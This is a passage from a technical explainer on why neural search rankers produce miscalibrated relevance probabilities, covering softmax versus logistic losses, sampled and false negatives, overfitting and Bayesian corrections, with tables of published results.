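The softmax rankers ranked documents better but estimated probabilities far worse. On both datasets, a ranker that gives every document a probability of 0 would have a lower ECE than they did. Since only 3.7% of Istella's documents are relevant, nearly all of their error on that dataset must come from probabilities that are too high.

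The difference in ranking quality probably overstates the benefit of the softmax loss. The softmax ranker seems to have been trained on all five grades in both parts of the study, because its nDCG@10 is identical to four decimals in the second part, where the rankers predict the grade itself. The logistic ranker was trained only on binary labels. A fairer comparison is with a pointwise ranker trained on the grades with squared error, which reached 0.4956 on Web30K and 0.6786 on Istella. The softmax ranker leads it by 0.005 and 0.019, compared with 0.044 and 0.060 over the logistic ranker.

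The third test used five months of data from Google's search advertising, where a model trains continuously on new clicks. The production model used the logistic loss. Replacing it with softmax lowered the average predicted click rate by 99.6%, which would turn a rate of 5% into 0.02%. For small probabilities, this is equivalent to lowering every logit by about 5.5. The error was in the opposite direction from Istella's, as expected if the overall level of the scores is arbitrary.

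The AUC within queries also fell, by 1.8%, and a change of just 0.5% matters commercially. Yan and colleagues attribute the decline to drift over the long training period. A correction fitted afterwards restored the average click rate but could not restore the ranking. Advertising is the only case in the study where the softmax loss harmed both calibration and ranking.

A later Google study is another check on how arbitrary the level of the scores is. In *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance*, Bai, Jagerman and colleagues (2022) trained a network with the same layer sizes on the same two public datasets. Their softmax ranker had a log loss of 23.8 on Web30K and 60.6 on Istella, compared with Yan and colleagues' 2.7 and 2.5, but their logistic ranker's log loss was within 0.02 of the earlier result on each dataset.

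### Adding an anchor during training

Three of the remedies that Yan and colleagues tested keep a ranking loss and add something that fixes the level. The simplest is a weighted sum:

combined loss = α × softmax loss + (1 − α) × logistic loss

The second part of the loss now penalizes a shift in the scores. The weight α sets the trade-off between calibration and ranking quality. Raising α steadily worsens calibration, while nDCG@10 improves up to a point and then only fluctuates.

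Another remedy gives the network two output layers on top of shared hidden layers. One output learns from the logistic loss and supplies the predictions. The other learns from the softmax loss and is used only during training. The softmax loss therefore affects the predictions only through the shared layers.

The third remedy adds a virtual document to every list, with a fixed score of 0 and a small label y₀. Yan and colleagues call the result the calibrated softmax loss:

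−Σ y_i s_i + (y₀ + Σ y_i) ln(1 + Σ_j e^(s_j))

The 1 inside the logarithm is e⁰, the virtual document's contribution. Raising all the real scores by the same amount lowers its share, so the loss now changes when the scores shift. At the minimum, the probability of relevance equals y₀e^s. This conversion is again an exponential, so a developer who applies a sigmoid out of habit will overpredict. With y₀ = 0.01, for example, documents with true probabilities of 0.60 and 0.02 have scores of 4.09 and 0.69, which the sigmoid would turn into 0.98 and 0.67. Adding a virtual document to the RankNet loss instead yields RankNet plus an ordinary logistic loss.

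| Method | Web30K nDCG@10 | Web30K ECE | Istella nDCG@10 | Istella ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic loss | 0.4566 | 0.1136 | 0.6379 | 0.0175 |
| Combined loss | 0.4971 | 0.1264 | 0.6857 | 0.0207 |
| Two outputs | 0.4952 | 0.1272 | 0.6615 | 0.0228 |
| Virtual document | 0.5014 | 0.1601 | 0.6980 | 0.0229 |

All three remedies removed the drift and most of the calibration error. The virtual document ranked as well as softmax but had the highest ECE of the three. On Web30K, its ECE was slightly above the 0.1491 of the plain softmax ranker with Platt scaling. The combined loss offers the widest range of compromises between ranking quality and calibration. It was also the only remedy Google tried on its advertising data, where it matched the production model's average click rate and raised the AUC by 0.9%.

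### Losses that agree on the target

Bai and colleagues found that the two parts of the combined loss conflict because their best scores differ. The best score is ln[P / (1 − P)] for the logistic loss and ln P plus a constant for the softmax loss. For two documents with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the best scores are 2.20 apart under the logistic loss and 0.59 apart under the softmax loss. For probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, the gaps are 0.70 and 0.69. The conflict should therefore be mild for rare events such as ad clicks and more serious where many documents are likely to be relevant.

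Their solution is to replace e^s in the softmax with σ(s):

compatible listwise loss = −(1/C) Σ y_i ln [σ(s_i) / Σ_j σ(s_j)]

Here C is the number of relevant documents. The loss is lowest when the values of σ(s_i) are proportional to the true probabilities. This alone does not fix their scale within each query, since halving all the values preserves the proportions. But the logistic loss is lowest when σ(s_i) = P_i, which also satisfies the condition, so the two losses can reach their minimum together. Bai and colleagues compared the methods on Web30K, Istella and a Yahoo dataset, and trained every method on binary labels.

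| Dataset | Measure | Logistic | Softmax | Logistic + softmax | Logistic + compatible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web30K | nDCG@10 | 0.4626 | 0.4578 | 0.4665 | 0.4680 |
| Web30K | Log loss | 0.5996 | 23.77 | 0.6239 | 0.6031 |
| Yahoo | nDCG@10 | 0.6852 | 0.6993 | 0.7008 | 0.7050 |
| Yahoo | Log loss | 0.4296 | 16.00 | 0.4626 | 0.4187 |
| Istella | nDCG@10 | 0.6560 | 0.6839 | 0.6861 | 0.6900 |
| Istella | Log loss | 0.0612 | 60.59 | 0.0643 | 0.0634 |

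The compatible combination had the best nDCG@10 on all three datasets and a lower log loss than the ordinary combination. On Web30K, where about half the documents count as relevant, the plain logistic loss even ranked better than softmax. The comparison with the logistic loss is not quite even, because the researchers chose its final version by log loss and the other methods' versions by nDCG@10, which favours each method on the measure used to choose it.

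They then tried both combinations on YouTube's search engine, which had used a logistic loss to predict clicks. The ordinary combination raised nDCG@10 by 0.15%, but log loss rose by 0.13% and the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the model separates clicks from non-clicks, fell by 0.37%. The compatible combination raised nDCG@10 by 0.13% and the area under the curve by 0.22%, while log loss rose by only 0.03%. In a live test on millions of users, this version increased the search click rate by 0.66%, and YouTube adopted it.

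*Joint Optimization of Ranking and Calibration with Contextualized Hybrid Model* (2022) gives each item one logit for a click and one for no click. The predicted click probability depends on the difference between the two, while a ranking loss compares logits across items. *Unconstrained Monotonic Calibration of Predictions in Deep Ranking Systems* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviews several related methods, including a distillation loss that transfers a teacher's ranking ability without disturbing the student's calibration.

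### Results for text rankers

The rankers in these Google studies were small networks trained on thousands of queries, and the public datasets supplied ready-made numerical features. Human judgments for text are much scarcer. Yu and colleagues had 97 TREC queries for training, and limited memory restricted them to a small fraction of the negatives per query. They compared an uncorrected BERT ranker with versions trained on TREC using the virtual-document loss. The ECE is in units of relevance grades, which run from 0 to 3.

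| Ranker | nDCG@10 | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| BERT ranker trained on MS MARCO, uncorrected | 0.494 | 0.320 |
| Same ranker, further trained with the virtual-document loss | 0.422 | 0.221 |
| General BERT trained with the virtual-document loss | 0.327 | 0.266 |
| Uncorrected ranker with Platt scaling | 0.494 | 0.125 |

The calibrated loss reduced the error but made the ranking much worse, and a two-parameter correction achieved both lower error and better ranking. With so few queries, this is a weak test of the loss. Yu and colleagues also compared four losses (squared error, softmax, a combination of the two, and the virtual-document loss). Replacing the query and passage with a language model's explanations improved calibration under all four, and had a larger effect than the choice of loss.

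Dinzinger and colleagues got a stronger result with rerankers they trained themselves. They used 100,000 MS MARCO queries, each with one relevant passage and 15 negatives. Their training loss was the sum of InfoNCE over the 16 passages and a logistic loss on every passage's "yes" score. The table compares their 9-billion-parameter model with Prism-9B, a published reranker built on the same language model, and with that language model before fine-tuning. The nDCG@10 values are averages over ten collections, and the other columns refer to DL19 to DL23.

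| Model | nDCG@10 | ECE | Passages with p ≥ 0.5, out of 100 | F1 of those passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned language model | 0.531 | 0.165 | 24.4 | 0.465 |
| Prism-9B | 0.590 | 0.242 | 26.0 | 0.507 |
| InfoNCE plus logistic loss | 0.594 | 0.111 | 8.7 | 0.466 |

The model trained with the combined loss ranked passages as well as Prism did, with less than half the calibration error. Its ECE matched that of Clef-Flash, a decision model of the same size (0.112). But it gave few passages a probability of 0.5 or more, and the set of passages that reached that threshold was worse than Prism's. Dinzinger and colleagues describe their 27-billion-parameter version, which had an ECE of 0.110, as underconfident because it kept only 7.9 passages per query. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the logistic loss, because they trained no version with InfoNCE alone and Prism may differ in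 its data as well as its loss.

Some developers use the two kinds of loss one after the other. *MagicSelector* (2026), a system that selects software tools for an AI agent, trains its reranker first with the logistic loss to obtain a stable scoring function, then with the softmax loss to improve the order. The softmax loss does not constrain the overall level of the scores, so the second stage can undo any calibration from the first. Adding the two losses together would constrain the level throughout training.

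### Miscalibration under the logistic loss

Translation invariance cannot explain all of the overprediction in neural rankers. MonoT5-3B was trained to answer "true" for relevant passages and "false" for others. With two possible answers, this amounts to a logistic loss on the difference between their logits, which constrains the level of the scores as well as the differences between them. Yet Zhuang and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.246 on DL20, and Dinzinger and colleagues found an average of 0.312 over the five TREC years. Unfamiliar text does not fully explain the error either, because DL20 uses the same passage collection as monoT5's training data.

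Penha and Hauff also trained their BERT rankers with cross-entropy, but those rankers were well calibrated when the test data matched the training data. A logistic loss fits the scores to how often the training pairs are labeled positive. monoT5's training pairs came from MS MARCO, where few passages are marked relevant and the negatives are unjudged, so the labels differ greatly from the judgments of TREC's assessors.

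## Sampled negatives and missing labels

The share of positive labels in a ranker's training data differs from the true probability of relevance for two reasons. Developers train on only some of the non-relevant pairs, which makes the ranker's probabilities too high, and annotators leave many relevant passages unmarked, which makes those probabilities too low.

### How sampling raises the probabilities

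Non-relevant passages vastly outnumber relevant ones, so developers usually keep all the positive pairs and only a fraction w of the negatives. This saves a lot of computation and need not reduce accuracy much. *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* (Wang, Zhang and Wang, 2021) proves that when positives are rare, the precision of a model's estimates depends on the number of positives. With enough data, discarding most negatives loses no information as long as the rest far outnumber the positives.

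But sampling does change the probabilities. Suppose a network cannot distinguish between 10,000 pairs, of which 100 are relevant. The true probability is 0.01. If the developer keeps one in 99 of the 9,900 negatives, 100 remain, and half of the training pairs are now relevant. The logistic loss is then lowest at a prediction of 0.50. In general, a pair with true probability p gets the probability

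q = p / (p + (1 − p)w)

In terms of logits, this is a constant shift:

ln [q / (1 − q)] = ln [p / (1 − p)] − ln w

With w = 1/99, the shift is ln 99, or about 4.6.

| True probability | True logit | Learned logit | Learned probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −6.91 | −2.31 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | −4.60 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | −2.20 | 2.40 | 0.92 |
| 0.50 | 0.00 | 4.60 | 0.99 |

The loss works correctly here, since 0.50 is the right probability for the sampled data. A constant shift doesn't change nDCG, so nDCG doesn't reveal the error. The shift can be far larger than 4.6. It would be about 16 with one positive and one random negative per query from a collection of 8.8 million passages, and a passage with a one-in-a-million chance of being relevant would then get a probability of 0.90.

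In *gSASRec*, Petrov and Macdonald (2023) derive the same formula for recommender systems that predict which item a user will choose next. One of their examples, SASRec, trains with one random negative per positive. For one user in a dataset of 3,416 films, its probabilities added up to 338, although only one film could come next. This is overprediction, although Petrov and Macdonald call it overconfidence.

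If w is known, the error is easy to undo. Advertising systems have the same problem because clicks are rare, and they can apply the inverse formula after training, as in *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014):

p = q / (q + (1 − q)/w)

For q = 0.50 and w = 1/99, this gives 0.01 again.

Another option is to change the weights in the loss. Petrov and Macdonald multiply the loss on each positive by a factor that can be as low as w. When it equals w, the model learns the true probabilities. With this loss and more negatives per positive, the probabilities for the same user added up to 1.06. *CriteoPrivateAds* (2025), an advertising dataset with a click rate of about 0.36 after sampling, instead gives the negatives a larger weight when evaluating a model. If the real click rate were 1%, each remaining negative would count about 56 times. Without such weights, the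 log loss would measure how well the model predicts clicks at the sampled rate rather than the real one.

### Adding non-relevant candidates

The same error appears when the training data is balanced but the test data is not. For example, the reliability curve of Penha and Hauff's BERT ranker was almost on the diagonal with one non-relevant reply per relevant one, but moved away from the diagonal as they added more non-relevant replies.

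If there are m non-relevant replies for each relevant one, and the extra non-relevant replies resemble those in training, the sampling formula gives true odds equal to the predicted odds divided by m. The predicted odds are therefore too high whenever m is greater than 1. The table gives the resulting share of relevant replies for a ranker perfectly calibrated on balanced data.

| Prediction | 1 non-relevant per relevant | 4 | 9 | 99 |
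|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.50 |

The curve falls below the diagonal, which means the ranker overpredicts. Predictions in the middle of the scale become inaccurate first, while a prediction of 0.99 is still nearly right with nine non-relevant candidates. The drop is smaller if the extra candidates are easier than those in training, because the ranker then gives most of them low scores and few reach the upper bins. Penha and Hauff point out that a production system searches all the replies, of which only a few among millions may be relevant.

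### Why no constant corrects for hard negatives

The inverse formula requires w to be the same for every pair. This is rarely true of text rankers, because a random passage is nearly always off topic and teaches the ranker little. Developers therefore run a search for each training query and take high-ranking passages that have no relevance mark. With these hard negatives, the chance that a non-relevant passage enters the training data depends on the passage. Wang and colleagues write this chance as π(x) and show that the model then learns

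learned logit = true logit − ln π(x)

The shift now differs from pair to pair. In the invented example below, passage A shares most of its words with the query, B shares some and C shares hardly any, so a keyword search is most likely to select A as a negative.

| Passage | True probability | Chance of selection if non-relevant | Logit shift | Learned probability | After the inverse formula with w = 0.5 |
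|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.91 | 0.83 |

A value of w that is right for A leaves the probabilities for B and C far too high. The learned probabilities are also in the wrong order, which no increasing correction can fix. Real hard negatives usually improve rankings, partly because a reranker mostly scores passages like A, which the first search step has already ranked highly. π(x) still varies among those candidates, but less.

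If π(x) is known, the developer can correct for it during training. Wang and colleagues add −ln π(x) to the logit when computing the loss and leave it out when making predictions, so the network learns the true logit. They tested the method on a click dataset of more than 0.3 trillion records. According to their analysis, it is better to sample more of the negatives that look likely to be positive, because these are the most informative.

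The method requires every negative to have some chance of being selected. If negatives come only from the top 100 search results, π(x) is zero for every lower-ranked passage, and the correction is infinite. The training data does not determine the scores of these passages, which may be why Penha and Hauff found a much larger calibration error when the negatives came from a different sampler.

*Regularized Adversarial Sampling and Deep Time-aware Attention for Click-Through Rate Prediction* (2019) trains an ad click model on adversarially chosen negatives. This improves the relative click estimates, which determine the ranking, but makes the absolute ones inaccurate, which is bad for bidding. To correct them, the paper divides the scores into many bins and replaces each score with the observed click rate in its bin. This corrects the average at each score, but two ads with the same score get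 the same correction, even if the sampler was far more likely to pick one of them as a negative.

### Relevant passages without a label

MS MARCO has about one passage marked relevant per query. If the sampler picks another relevant passage, training treats it as a negative, which makes it a false negative. If annotators mark a relevant passage with probability c, then among pairs with true probability of relevance p, the share labeled positive is only cp. For example, if annotators marked a quarter of the relevant passages, a ranker trained on all the pairs would learn 0.225 for pairs whose true probability is 0.90.

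Missing labels can be corrected for if the process behind them is known. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) studies training data in which each displayed ad is immediately recorded as a negative, then recorded again as a positive if it is clicked later. For example, 100 displays with 25 clicks produce 125 records, and the model learns a click probability b of 25/125, or 0.20. Since every click produces exactly one false negative, b / (1 − b) recovers the true value of 0.25. MS MARCO has no such rule for its missing labels, and its workers could not label relevant passages they never saw.

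Several teams have tried to count the false negatives. *RocketQA* (2020), which introduced a method of training embedding models, examined the top-ranked unlabeled passages for 100 questions and found that about 70% were correct answers or highly relevant.

Later studies used language models to judge relevance. In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to screen the hard negatives of 485,823 MS MARCO training examples, about 25 per example, and GPT-4o to recheck the suspicious ones. GPT-4o found at least one false negative in 326,301 examples, or 67%. The paper's text gives the share as 56%, but its other totals agree with the higher count. Across all seven datasets in the study, 58% of the affected examples had one false negative and 19% had two. Since MS MARCO supplied 92% of the affected examples, these figures suggest that roughly 4%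 to 7% of its hard negatives were false.

*ARHN* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model, Qwen3-32B, to extract an answer from each passage, if there is one, and then rank the answers. It relabels a negative as a positive if its answer ranks above that of the passage marked relevant, and removes it from the training data if its answer ranks below. On average, it relabelled 1.6 of the ten hard negatives per query and removed 2.2.

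These rates depend heavily on the judge. The smaller Qwen3-8B relabelled 3.1 of the ten and removed 3.9. On 500 pairs, Cohen's kappa with human assessors (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) was only 0.373 for the larger model and 0.312 for the smaller. The three studies also looked at different passages, and the top of a result list contains a higher share of relevant passages than the first 25 or so. All three still found that false negatives are common among the passages that developers prefer as hard negatives.

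One MS MARCO query in Choi and colleagues' paper is about normal numbers for glaucoma. The passage labelled relevant gives normal eye pressure as 12 to 21 millimetres of mercury, and two of the negatives give it as 10 to 21. If a ranker gives all three passages the same probability of relevance, the logistic loss is lowest when that probability is 0.33, although an assessor might well judge all three relevant.

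### Opposite errors in the same data

Sampling and missing labels usually occur together. If annotators mark a share c of the relevant passages and the developer keeps a fraction w of the unmarked ones, the ranker learns

q = cp / (cp + (1 − cp)w)

The table uses c = 0.25 and w = 0.1.

| True probability | Missing labels only | Sampling only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
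| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

With both errors, the ranker underestimates probabilities of relevance above two-thirds and overestimates those below. No passage can score above 0.77, however clearly it answers the query. The reliability curve is steeper than the diagonal, as it is for an underconfident ranker.

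The balance between the two errors depends on how the developer chooses negatives. Random negatives almost never include a relevant passage, so most of the error comes from sampling and the ranker overpredicts. Hard negatives include many passages that look like answers, so missing labels matter more for the passages that should score highest. This may be one reason the rerankers that Dinzinger and colleagues trained on MS MARCO gave so few passages a probability of 0.5 or more. Only 6% of their training pairs were positive, whereas 20% of the passages in Yu and colleagues' TREC data count as relevant.

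Removing false negatives can cause the opposite error, making the ranker overestimate the probability of relevance. One common filter discards any negative whose score is more than 95% of the positive's. Suppose 60% of the unmarked passages above that limit are relevant. The filter also removes the 40% that are not, so only positives remain in that range of the training data, and the ranker learns a probability close to 1.

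Relabelling does not have this flaw if the judge is accurate, and it improves ranking. The same embedding model had an average nDCG@10 of 0.508 on 16 BEIR collections when trained on the original labels, 0.515 with the labels of Thakur and colleagues, and 0.521 with those of Choi and colleagues. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, the average fell to 0.501. Neither team measured calibration, so the effect on probabilities is unknown. Developers cannot check it with MS MARCO's original labels because some are missing, which also affects any correction fitted on them, such as Platt scaling.

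### Relaxed labels

Another approach is to make the training targets less strict to allow for wrong labels. *Calibrating Language Models for Neural Ranking under Noisy Supervision with Relaxed Labels* (Sharma, Vollmers and Ngonga Ngomo, 2025) replaces the target of 1 for a relevant document with a range from 1 − α to 1. With α = 0.2, a prediction between 0.8 and 1 has no loss, so training doesn't push predictions all the way to 1.

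The experiment simulated bad labels by replacing the relevant document with a similar but non-relevant one for up to 5% of the training queries. The table compares the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of the embedding model E5 on MS MARCO under an ordinary pairwise loss and under relaxed labels.

| Queries with a wrong positive | ECE, pairwise loss | ECE, relaxed labels | MRR, pairwise loss | MRR, relaxed labels |
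|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.042 | 0.027 | 0.882 | 0.916 |
| 1% | 0.154 | 0.122 | 0.878 | 0.917 |
| 2% | 0.202 | 0.218 | 0.876 | 0.916 |
| 4% | 0.297 | 0.316 | 0.854 | 0.913 |
| 5% | 0.315 | 0.329 | 0.681 | 0.911 |

Relaxed labels protected the ranking almost completely. They also reduced the ECE on clean or nearly clean data, but at 2% noise and above, the ECE was slightly higher than with the ordinary loss. On Mintaka, a dataset of questions about entities, relaxed labels gave a lower ECE at every noise level.

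The rise in ECE is too large to come from the wrong labels alone. Swapping 5% of the positives changes the share of positive labels in any group of similar pairs by only about five percentage points, yet the ECE rose by 27 points or more. The measure may be part of the problem, because the published formula adds up the absolute difference between prediction and label for every pair instead of first averaging within each bin. By this formula, a perfectly calibrated prediction of 0.5 has an error of 0.5. The formula also uses softmax shares, so like the top-five ECE, it ignores the overall level of the scores. Sharma and colleagues conclude that ECE may not suit rankers trained on noisy labels.

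The experiment also addresses a different fault from the main one in MS MARCO, where the marked passage is usually relevant and the errors are among the unmarked ones. A looser target for the marked passage does not correct the error when the training data lists a relevant passage as a negative.

### When the base rate changes in use

A ranker calibrated on its developer's test data may not stay calibrated on other data, because the share of relevant candidates depends on the first search step, the number of candidates and the query.

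The first two matter only because real scores miss some of the evidence in the query and the passage. Among passages with the same score, those that the search step ranked higher may therefore be relevant more often. If the score captured all the evidence, the search step's choice would add no information, because that step uses the same text.

LinkedIn's search reranker normally scores 250 candidates per query, but the average drops to 130 when traffic is heavy (Borisyuk, Vasudevan et al., 2026, *Semantic Search At LinkedIn*). Suppose it gives a score of 0.5 to 100 passages from the first 130 ranks, 60 of them relevant, and to 50 passages from the remaining ranks, 15 of them relevant. With all 250 candidates, half of the passages with that score are relevant, so the score is right. With only 130 candidates, 60% are relevant, so the score is too low. Switching to a weaker first-stage retriever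 would instead make the score too high, because fewer of the passages given that score would be relevant.

Differences between queries are harder to deal with, because sampling often removes them from the training data. Suppose query 1 has 2 relevant passages among 100 candidates and query 2 has 50. If the developer samples one positive and one negative from each, both queries have a base rate of 50% in training. For query 1, the sample contains half of the relevant passages but only 1 in 98 of the others, so the logits are too high by ln 49, or 3.9. For query 2, the two fractions are equal, so there is no shift. A passage with a true probability of 0.5 would get 0.98 for the first query and 0.5 for the second. Training with a logistic loss therefore discards the query's base rate, much as InfoNCE does, if every query contributes the same mix of positives and negatives.

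LinkedIn deliberately made a related change to its people search model, whose predicted probabilities for rare actions, such as follows and messages, had fallen towards zero. Borisyuk and colleagues began taking negatives for each action only from queries in which someone had performed that action. This raised the predicted probabilities for rare actions fivefold on average without changing the ranking measures. The researchers also cite sampling during training as a cause of miscalibration and fit a separate correction to the scores.

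If the base rate in use were known, correcting for it would take one addition:

new logit = old logit + ln (odds in use) − ln (odds in training)

For a ranker trained on balanced data and used where 8% of the candidates are relevant, the formula subtracts 2.4 from every logit, which lowers a score of 0.90 to 0.44. But 8% would be an average over many queries, and the formula requires the base rate for the current query, which may be zero. Training sets in which every query has a passage marked relevant contain no examples of queries with a base rate of zero.

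## Overfitting and unfamiliar data

Sampled negatives and missing labels distort a ranker's probabilities even if the network learns exactly how often similar training pairs are positive. Large networks can add further errors by memorising individual training pairs, which makes their logits too large, and by giving extreme scores to texts unlike any in the training data.

### How training inflates the logits

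A network trained with the logistic loss learns the share of relevant pairs only within groups of pairs that it cannot distinguish. But a large network has enough weights to fit each training label separately, given enough passes over the data. Each pair is then its own group, in which the share of relevant pairs is either 0% or 100%.

In the earlier example, only one of the three glaucoma passages is marked relevant. A network that cannot tell the passages apart learns a score of 0.33 for each. If it learns to recognise the wording of each passage, the loss keeps falling as the marked passage's score approaches 1 and the other two scores approach 0.

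Once every training pair is on the correct side of zero, multiplying all the logits by a number greater than 1 always reduces the loss. For a relevant pair, the slope of the loss is

d/ds [−ln σ(s)] = −(1 − σ(s))

The slope of the loss is −0.20 at a probability of 0.80 and −0.01 at 0.99. It approaches zero but never reaches it, so the loss has no minimum at any finite scale.

Suppose a ranker gives every relevant training pair a logit of 1.39 and every other training pair −1.39. On new pairs it uses the same two logits, but the sign is correct only 80% of the time. A logit of 1.39 means odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.80. Doubling a logit squares the odds, so doubling this one would raise the odds to 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94, with no new evidence, and the sign would be correct no more often.

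| Logits multiplied by | Probability of the likelier label | Training loss | Loss on new pairs | ECE on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.405 | 0.544 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.061 | 0.615 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.996 | 0.004 | 1.113 | 0.20 |

The order of the new pairs is the same in every row.

Inflating the logits moves probabilities away from 0.5, which causes overconfidence rather than overprediction. Most candidates in a search have probabilities below 0.5, so inflation lowers them. It can still make overprediction worse if another error has already pushed non-relevant documents above 0.5. The table shows the effect of doubling the logits of the four documents from the earlier examples, with and without a shift of 3, which sampled negatives might cause.

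| True probability | Logit doubled | Logit + 3 | Logit + 3, then doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.999 |
| 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Sum: 1.02 | 0.86 | 2.85 | 2.96 |

Doubling alone lowers the expected number of relevant documents. After the shift, doubling raises it slightly, and the document with a 10% chance of being relevant ends up at 0.83.

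### Image classifiers and pretrained transformers

Guo and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2017. A 2005 study had found that neural networks usually gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class tasks. Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, an older five-layer design, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its confidence was much higher than its accuracy.

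During one training run, log loss on the test images got worse while the error rate continued to fall, from 29% to 27%. The network was still getting better at choosing the right class while its probabilities got worse. A developer who stops training at the lowest error rate would keep a version with worse probabilities than an earlier one.

Guo and colleagues then found that adding or widening layers raised the ECE, even where it reduced the error rate. Batch normalisation, which standardises the values inside a network during training, made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated. Strengthening weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the ECE, which kept falling well beyond the setting with the best accuracy. Guo and colleagues point out that poor calibration was associated with greater capacity and weak regularisation in these experiments, but that this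 does not establish the cause.

Those networks started from random weights and went through the same images hundreds of times. Modern rankers start from a language model that has already learned from large amounts of text, so their training for relevance can be much shorter. Penha and Hauff trained BERT for a single pass with a very small learning rate, and its ECE on matching data was at most 0.006. BERT is far larger than the ResNet, so size alone does not make a network overconfident. A single pass gives a network little chance to memorise labels, so the result may not hold for longer training.

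Some relevance models have logits on the wrong scale. *Post-Calibration Reliability Reranking of Relevance Decisions via Label-wise Monotone Projection* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.183 for relevance decisions on shopping searches. Dividing all the logits by one fitted number reduced it to 0.013 and left the accuracy at 57.1%, so most of the calibration error came from the scale of the logits. The improvement alone doesn't prove that the logits were too large, since one fitted number can also correct logits that are too small.

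### Scores far from the training data

A network can also be overconfident about inputs unlike any in its training data. The clearest theory concerns ReLU networks, whose units output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the input space into regions, and the logit is a linear function of the input within each one. An input that moves outwards in a straight line eventually stays in one region, where the logit usually keeps rising or falling at a constant rate.

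Suppose the logit along such a line is 0.5δ − 1, where δ is the distance from the centre, and all the training data lie within a distance of 6. At the edge of the data, the logit is 2 and the probability is 0.88. At a distance of 20, the logit is 9 and the probability is 0.9999, although no training example is nearby. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) restates a 2019 theorem that confidence approaches 1 in almost every direction as the distance grows.

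The theorem doesn't apply directly to text rankers. A passage can't be multiplied by a constant, and transformers rescale their internal vectors at every layer, which limits the size of the logit. But a weaker version of the problem remains, because the loss depends only on the training pairs. Nothing in it keeps the model from giving an extreme score to a text unlike those it was trained on.

Kristiadi and colleagues identify the use of a single set of weights as the main cause of this overconfidence. Many other sets would fit the training data about as well, and they would disagree about unfamiliar inputs. A Bayesian network averages the predictions of all plausible sets, giving more weight to the likelier ones. If the logit has mean m and variance v across these sets, the average probability is approximately

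p ≈ σ(m / √(1 + πv/8))

| Input | Mean logit | Standard deviation | σ(mean logit) | Averaged probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 4 | 0.5 | 0.982 | 0.978 |
| Unfamiliar | 4 | 3 | 0.982 | 0.87 |
| Unfamiliar, ten times as far out | 40 | 30 | 1.000 | 0.89 |

The mean and standard deviation of the logit both grow with distance, so their ratio levels off. In this example, the averaged probability cannot exceed 0.894. Dividing all the logits by a constant would not limit the probability in this way, because the logits would still grow with distance.

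Kristiadi and colleagues prove that, for two-class ReLU networks, a limit exists even if only the last layer's weights vary. A developer can add this variation to a finished network by fitting a bell curve around its trained weights. The developer also chooses the assumed spread of the weights before training. A larger spread lowers confidence far from the data, but it also lowers confidence for familiar inputs, which can make the network underconfident there. The averaging never moves a probability across 0.5, but it can change a ranking because v differs between documents.

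### Ensembles and repeated passes with dropout

Penha and Hauff tested two approximations of this average on their BERT rankers. The first was an ensemble of several copies of BERT, trained on the same data from different random starting points. The second was a single copy run several times with dropout switched on. In both cases, they used the mean of the predictions as the probability of relevance.

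On average over 15 combinations of training and test data, the ensemble reduced the ECE by 14% and dropout reduced it by 10%. The table groups the combinations by how the test data differed from the training data.

| Test data | Combinations | Ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 3 | −18% | −23% |
| Another dataset | 6 | −7% | −5% |
| Another source of incorrect replies | 6 | −19% | −8% |

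The improvement was smallest on other datasets, although averaging should in theory help most on unfamiliar data. The ensemble made calibration worse in three of the 15 combinations, by 23% to 25%, and dropout made it worse in two, by 6% and 8%. For each method, only four of the 15 changes were statistically significant. The absolute gains were small because the errors were already small. The ensemble lowered the mean ECE from about 0.019 to 0.016. In the worst case, BERT trained on Ubuntu chats and tested with random incorrect replies, the ensemble lowered the ECE only from 0.050 to about 0.046.

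The variance of the predictions also helped with ranking and with detecting lists that had no correct reply. Penha and Hauff subtracted from each reply's mean score a multiple of its variance and a term for how its predictions varied with those of other replies. This put the correct reply first about 2% more often on average, and up to 17% more often when the incorrect replies came from a different source. They also trained a classifier to detect lists with no correct reply. Adding the dropout variances to the mean scores raised its F1 by a third on average, and from 0.565 to 0.942 in the case where calibration was worst.

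### A Bayesian last layer

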